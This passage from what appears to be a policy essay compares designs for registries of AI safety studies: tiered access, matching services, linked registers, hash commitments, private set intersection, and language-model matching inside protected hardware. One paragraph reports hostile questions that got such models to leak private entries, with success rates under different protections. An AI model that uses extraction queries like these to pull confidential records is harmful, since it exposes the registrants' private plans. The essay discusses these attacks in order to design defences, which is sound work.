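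A thief would gain almost nothing by breaking in, because everything except the filings awaiting review would already be public. No other design is as safe against theft. But the developer in project B would probably refuse to file or, if the law required it, describe the study so vaguely that the researchers running its twin wouldn't recognise it. The editor also couldn't easily stop readers from combining individually harmless records, as in the earlier example where three records together suggested that a new model was close to release.

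### Tiered access

The Defense Department kept its projects out of FEDRIP but had its own registry, the Work Unit Information System, which the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC) ran. In 1990 it held about 210,000 records, about 30,000 of them for active work, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The Work Unit Information System* (1990). The office responsible for a project was supposed to file a record within 30 days of starting it and update the record at least yearly. Every record needed an unclassified title, and the office marked each keyword and each paragraph of description with its level of secrecy. Another code specified who could read the record, for example only the government and its contractors.

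DTIC applied its "need to know" rule when somebody searched. DTIC's *Registration* explains that the centre kept a file on each user's security clearance and subjects of interest, and checked every request against it. An engineer cleared to read secret records about engines might therefore be unable to get a secret record about explosives. People mostly searched to find work on a subject or scientists they could contact, and department rules required staff to search before starting anything new.

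More than a third of the projects were classified, but fewer than 1% of the summaries were. This suggests that people can usually describe secret work in terms their employer considers safe for a fairly wide audience. The low figure probably makes the system look better than it was, because records that were top secret or concerned intelligence went to the National Security Agency instead, and staff may have left out other projects that were hard to describe. In 1989, more than 45% of Air Force contracts had no matching record, though some of those contracts were not for research.

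Project B's record could work in a similar way. The public would see nothing. Biology specialists at other approved organisations would see the topic and an outline of the method, which would be enough for the twin to get in touch through the registry. Officials would also see the developer's name and the results. For project C, the middle tier would be partner institutes in other countries.

The main danger is that one office would hold everything, and every extra reader could leak it. If 500 people can read the sensitive tier and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks that year is 39%. With 50 readers, the chance is 5%.

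The Defense Department has a stricter registry for research that its contractors choose and pay for themselves. Large contractors must file a record of every unclassified project they want the government to reimburse, according to the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. After filing, they cannot look up any records, including their own. Only department staff with a direct interest in the technology may search, and an official who reveals a trade secret can face a fine, prison and dismissal. More than half of the projects came from companies with no duty to file. SSIE never got this level of voluntary participation from industry, but the defense contractors had a special reason to volunteer because the readers were potential customers.

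A registry like this might be acceptable to project B's developer, but the twin would hear nothing unless an official noticed both tests, and officials may not look. GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2020) found that the Defense Department did not know how contractors' projects fitted its own technology goals, although it was reimbursing $4 billion to $5 billion of this research a year. According to Defense One's *Pentagon, Defense Contractors Are Out Of Step On Tech Innovation, GAO Finds* (2020), staff made very little use of the database, and department policy did not require them to consider the projects when planning research.

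### A closed matching service

A matching service would collect full records but let nobody search them. When a team filed a project, the service would compare it with the others and tell the team only whether its project overlapped with existing work. If both teams agreed, the service would introduce them.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which research groups submit lists of their current projects to an AI model on protected hardware and learn only whether they are competing with each other. Human specialists could make the comparison instead, but they would know every group's plans, and a group might doubt that they were neutral.

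Even a yes-or-no answer about whether a matching project exists reveals some information. If there are only about five developers, a team whose project matches project B would learn from a "yes" that a rival is running a biology test and may have a new model nearly ready. A dishonest team could also file invented projects to see which ones matched. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one possibility among 1,024, so the service would need to limit the number of filings and check that the projects were real.

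A breach could be as bad as in a tiered registry, because the service has to keep old records to compare them with new ones. But fewer people could read the records and leak them.

### Linked registers, and an old dispute

With linked registers, each university, developer and institute keeps its own records in a shared format, and nobody holds a complete copy. A search goes to every register, and each organisation decides what its register will release. A thief who breaks into one register gets only that organisation's records. McKernon and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for registries of AI models, in which each government runs its own registry to compatible standards.

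If a team searches a rival's register for biology tests, the rival learns what the team is planning, unless a neutral office passes on the question without naming the team. Searches across many registers would also often be incomplete. If 20 registers each work 95% of the time and fail independently, only 36% of searches will get replies from all 20. An organisation that keeps its own register could also delete an embarrassing record, and no one else would have a copy.

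The American dispute over central versus linked registers was still unresolved in 1984, and neither side had made a full case. The consultants who recommended a network in 1969 did not quantify its costs and benefits, and GAO could not find out why their report had not been published. The Grace Commission, which promised large savings from a compulsory central database and other measures, did not discuss the network. GAO thought only an extensive study could settle the question.

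Computers have made databases much easier to link, so for AI safety the choice probably depends more on trust. Government institutes that already cooperate could link their registers fairly easily, and each could still honour its own agreements with developers. But rival developers might refuse to answer one another's questions.

The table shows how the three projects would fare if the developer and the institute refused to put projects B and C on an open list but registered them under the other designs.

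| Design | What the public learns | What other research teams learn | What officials learn | Twins it would catch | What a breach would release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open list | A in full | A in full | A in full | A's | Almost nothing new |
| Tiered access | A in full | A in full; an outline of B or C, if approved for that subject | All three in full | All three, if the twins search | All three in full |
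| Matching service | Nothing | Whether their own project overlaps with another | Nothing, unless a law gives them access | All three, if the matching is accurate | All three in full, unless the thief cannot decrypt them |
| Linked registers | A in full | A in full; whatever the developer and institute will release about B and C | The same, unless a law gives them more | A's and probably C's | One organisation's records |

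A registry could combine these designs. Project A could go on an open list, institutes could share project C in a restricted tier, and developers could send projects like B to a matching service, where officials could inspect the records. Someone would have to run all three systems, but most university records would not need protection.

### Proving a date without showing the plan

A team may want to prove that it had a plan by a certain date without letting anyone read it. Project B's developer, for instance, might want to fix the result that would count as worrying before the test begins, but keep the details from other people and from the model. A cryptographic commitment makes this possible:

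1. The developer writes down the plan, *m*, and generates a long random number, *r*.
2. It puts both through a hash function, *H*, which turns any text into a short code. A common function called SHA-256 produces 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code or to find a second text that produces it.
3. The developer sends the registry only the code, *H*(*r*, *m*), and the registry publishes it with the date.
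4. After the test, the developer releases *r* and *m*. Anyone can recompute the code, and if it matches, the plan has not changed.

The random number stops people from guessing the plan behind a code. Suppose the plan is a form with 40 possible topics, 12 starting months and 25 team sizes. There are only 12,000 possible plans, so without the random number a laptop could compute the code for every one almost instantly and find the match.

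Anthropic has reportedly used commitments for software flaws that its Mythos Preview model found. According to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), the company published codes for various unrepaired flaws and promised to replace them later with links to the details.

A commitment proves only that a document existed by a certain date, and only if people trust the registry's dates. It doesn't show that the plan was sensible or that the developer followed it. The developer could also commit to ten plans and later reveal whichever suited the results. The registry could prevent this by accepting only one commitment per study and setting a deadline for revealing the plan. If the developer missed the deadline, officials would know which study to ask about.

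### Finding common entries

Private set intersection lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. In an example from *Private Set Intersection* (2019), one list contains a, b, c and d, and the other contains a, c, e, f, g and h. The first organisation should learn that they share a and c, but nothing about the other four entries on the second list.

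One common method relies on the fact that raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. Suppose project B's developer and its twin have each listed their projects using standard subject codes:

1. Each developer turns every code *x* into a number, *h*(*x*), using the same public rule. Each also picks a secret power, *a* for project B's developer and *b* for the twin.
2. Project B's developer raises each of its numbers to the power *a* and sends the twin the results.
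3. The twin raises these to the power *b* and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own numbers, raised to the power *b* and shuffled.
4. Project B's developer raises the twin's numbers to the power *a*. Any code on both lists now appears as the same number, *h*(*x*)<sup>*ab*</sup>, in both sets.

Both developers keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, which makes the secret powers very hard to work out. For example, suppose the prime is 23, the shared entry is 4, and the secret powers are 3 for project B's developer and 5 for the twin. Project B's developer turns 4 into 18, and the twin turns 18 into 3. In the other order, the twin turns 4 into 12, and project B's developer turns 12 into 3. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent.

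The method usually reveals how many entries are on each list, so a rival could learn how many projects a developer has. Developers could hide the number by adding dummy entries. Cheating is a more serious problem. If there are only 500 subject codes, a developer could claim to be working on all 500 and learn the other's whole list. Limiting the length of each list would help, as would having both developers commit to their lists beforehand so that an auditor could later check them against real projects.

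### Projects described in different words

Neither hashing nor private set intersection can detect that two differently worded descriptions mean the same thing. Suppose project B is titled "Novice uplift in pathogen culture" and its twin is titled "Can chatbots teach amateurs to grow germs?" A biologist would see the similarity at once, but the titles share no useful words. A hash function would give them unrelated codes, as it would if they differed by a single comma, and private set intersection would find no match. Some versions of private set intersection allow for small differences. *Fast and Fuzzy Private Set Intersection* (2014) suggests using approximate matching to draw up a meeting agenda from participants' private lists of topics. But even these versions "cannot match records by meaning", according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He,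 2026).

Standard subject codes would help if everyone chose the same ones. This can take a lot of work, as NIH's list of 11,000 terms shows. Even then, GAO found that a searcher needed to know both the subject and the terms. Specialists also had to interpret the records before they could find duplication or gaps, or divide a project's cost among several technologies. The Department of Agriculture agreed and said it was impossible to divide the money among research categories automatically.

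Language models make parts of this much easier. A model can identify the two biology titles as related without anyone having assigned codes to them, so a small registry could probably do without a list like NIH's. According to DTIC's website, DTIC is piloting two natural-language search tools for its nearly one million public records.

Private matching is harder because the model has to read both descriptions. Cryptographers can run a language model on encrypted text, but Duddu and He cite a system that took about five minutes to produce each word or part of a word with a fairly small model. At that speed, comparing a new project with 1,499 others would take more than five days even if each answer were one word, and longer descriptions would probably make it slower.

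Duddu and He instead ran models inside protected hardware, which keeps data hidden from the computer's owner and can issue a signed proof of which program it ran. In a test using encyclopaedia summaries from 14 categories, they asked three small models to name the categories that several private lists had in common. With the privacy protections on, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer and larger models would probably do better, but deciding whether two safety studies duplicate each other is harder than recognising a broad category.

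The models could also leak what they read. Without the protections, hostile questions got them to reveal private entries in half to nearly all attempts. The protections reduced this to between 2% and 4%. At 4%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Shumailov and colleagues propose limiting the damage by allowing the model to answer only yes or no. They accept that their guarantees are weaker than mathematical proofs, and that an attacker might learn something from, for example, how long the hardware takes to answer.

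People would still have to check the matches. Suppose a model compares a new project with 1,499 others and wrongly reports an overlap 1% of the time. It will produce about 15 false alarms even if the project has no duplicates. A specialist could read 15 short records in about an hour. If nobody checked them, the service would wrongly notify about 15 teams that they had a competitor, and some might abandon good work. GAO's finding still seems mostly right, though specialists would have far less to read than they did in 1984.

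### Rules for delay, withdrawal and omission

Some records are sensitive only for a while. The Defense Department's form let staff specify at the start a date or event after which a classified record's contents would become unclassified. Project B's record could become public when the developer released the model or after 18 months, whichever came first. The record of a study of an unfixed weakness could become public once the weakness was fixed. The registry should release these records automatically unless somebody outside the developer approves an extension, because a busy company would have little reason to remember to release them. It could also publish new records in batches every three months, so that readers could infer less from the date a record appeared.

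Sometimes a project becomes sensitive after it has started, and the registry needs to withdraw its record without drawing attention to the gap. Project A's sample record is numbered ASR-2026-0417. If 0416 and 0418 were public, a reader would notice that 0417 was missing. Random numbers would avoid this. The registry could also wait 30 days before publishing any record, because it cannot withdraw copies that people have already made.

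Officials need to know about every withdrawal, or a developer could withdraw a record to hide an abandoned test. The registry could keep all old versions in a closed archive and require a written reason for each withdrawal. To prove that it had not altered the archive, it could publish a daily cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the archive's contents. The code would change every day as new records arrived, so a change would not reveal a withdrawal to the public.

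The safest way to protect some information is not to collect it. People checking for duplicate work or whether the study finished don't need the text of a working attack on a chatbot, or the hazardous tasks in project B and their answers. The registry's form could ban such details and use short fields with fixed choices where possible, since people are most likely to include something dangerous in open-ended answers. The team would keep the details in its own secure files and give the registry a commitment to them, which an inspector could later check against the originals.

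Developers should not make the final decision about what to omit, because they could call anything embarrassing a hazard. A small panel could write the rules in advance and settle disputes. It would include specialists in biology and computer security, and someone who represents the registry's readers. The panel would publish the general categories of banned information, such as "instructions for bypassing safeguards", but not the specific topics that worried it most.
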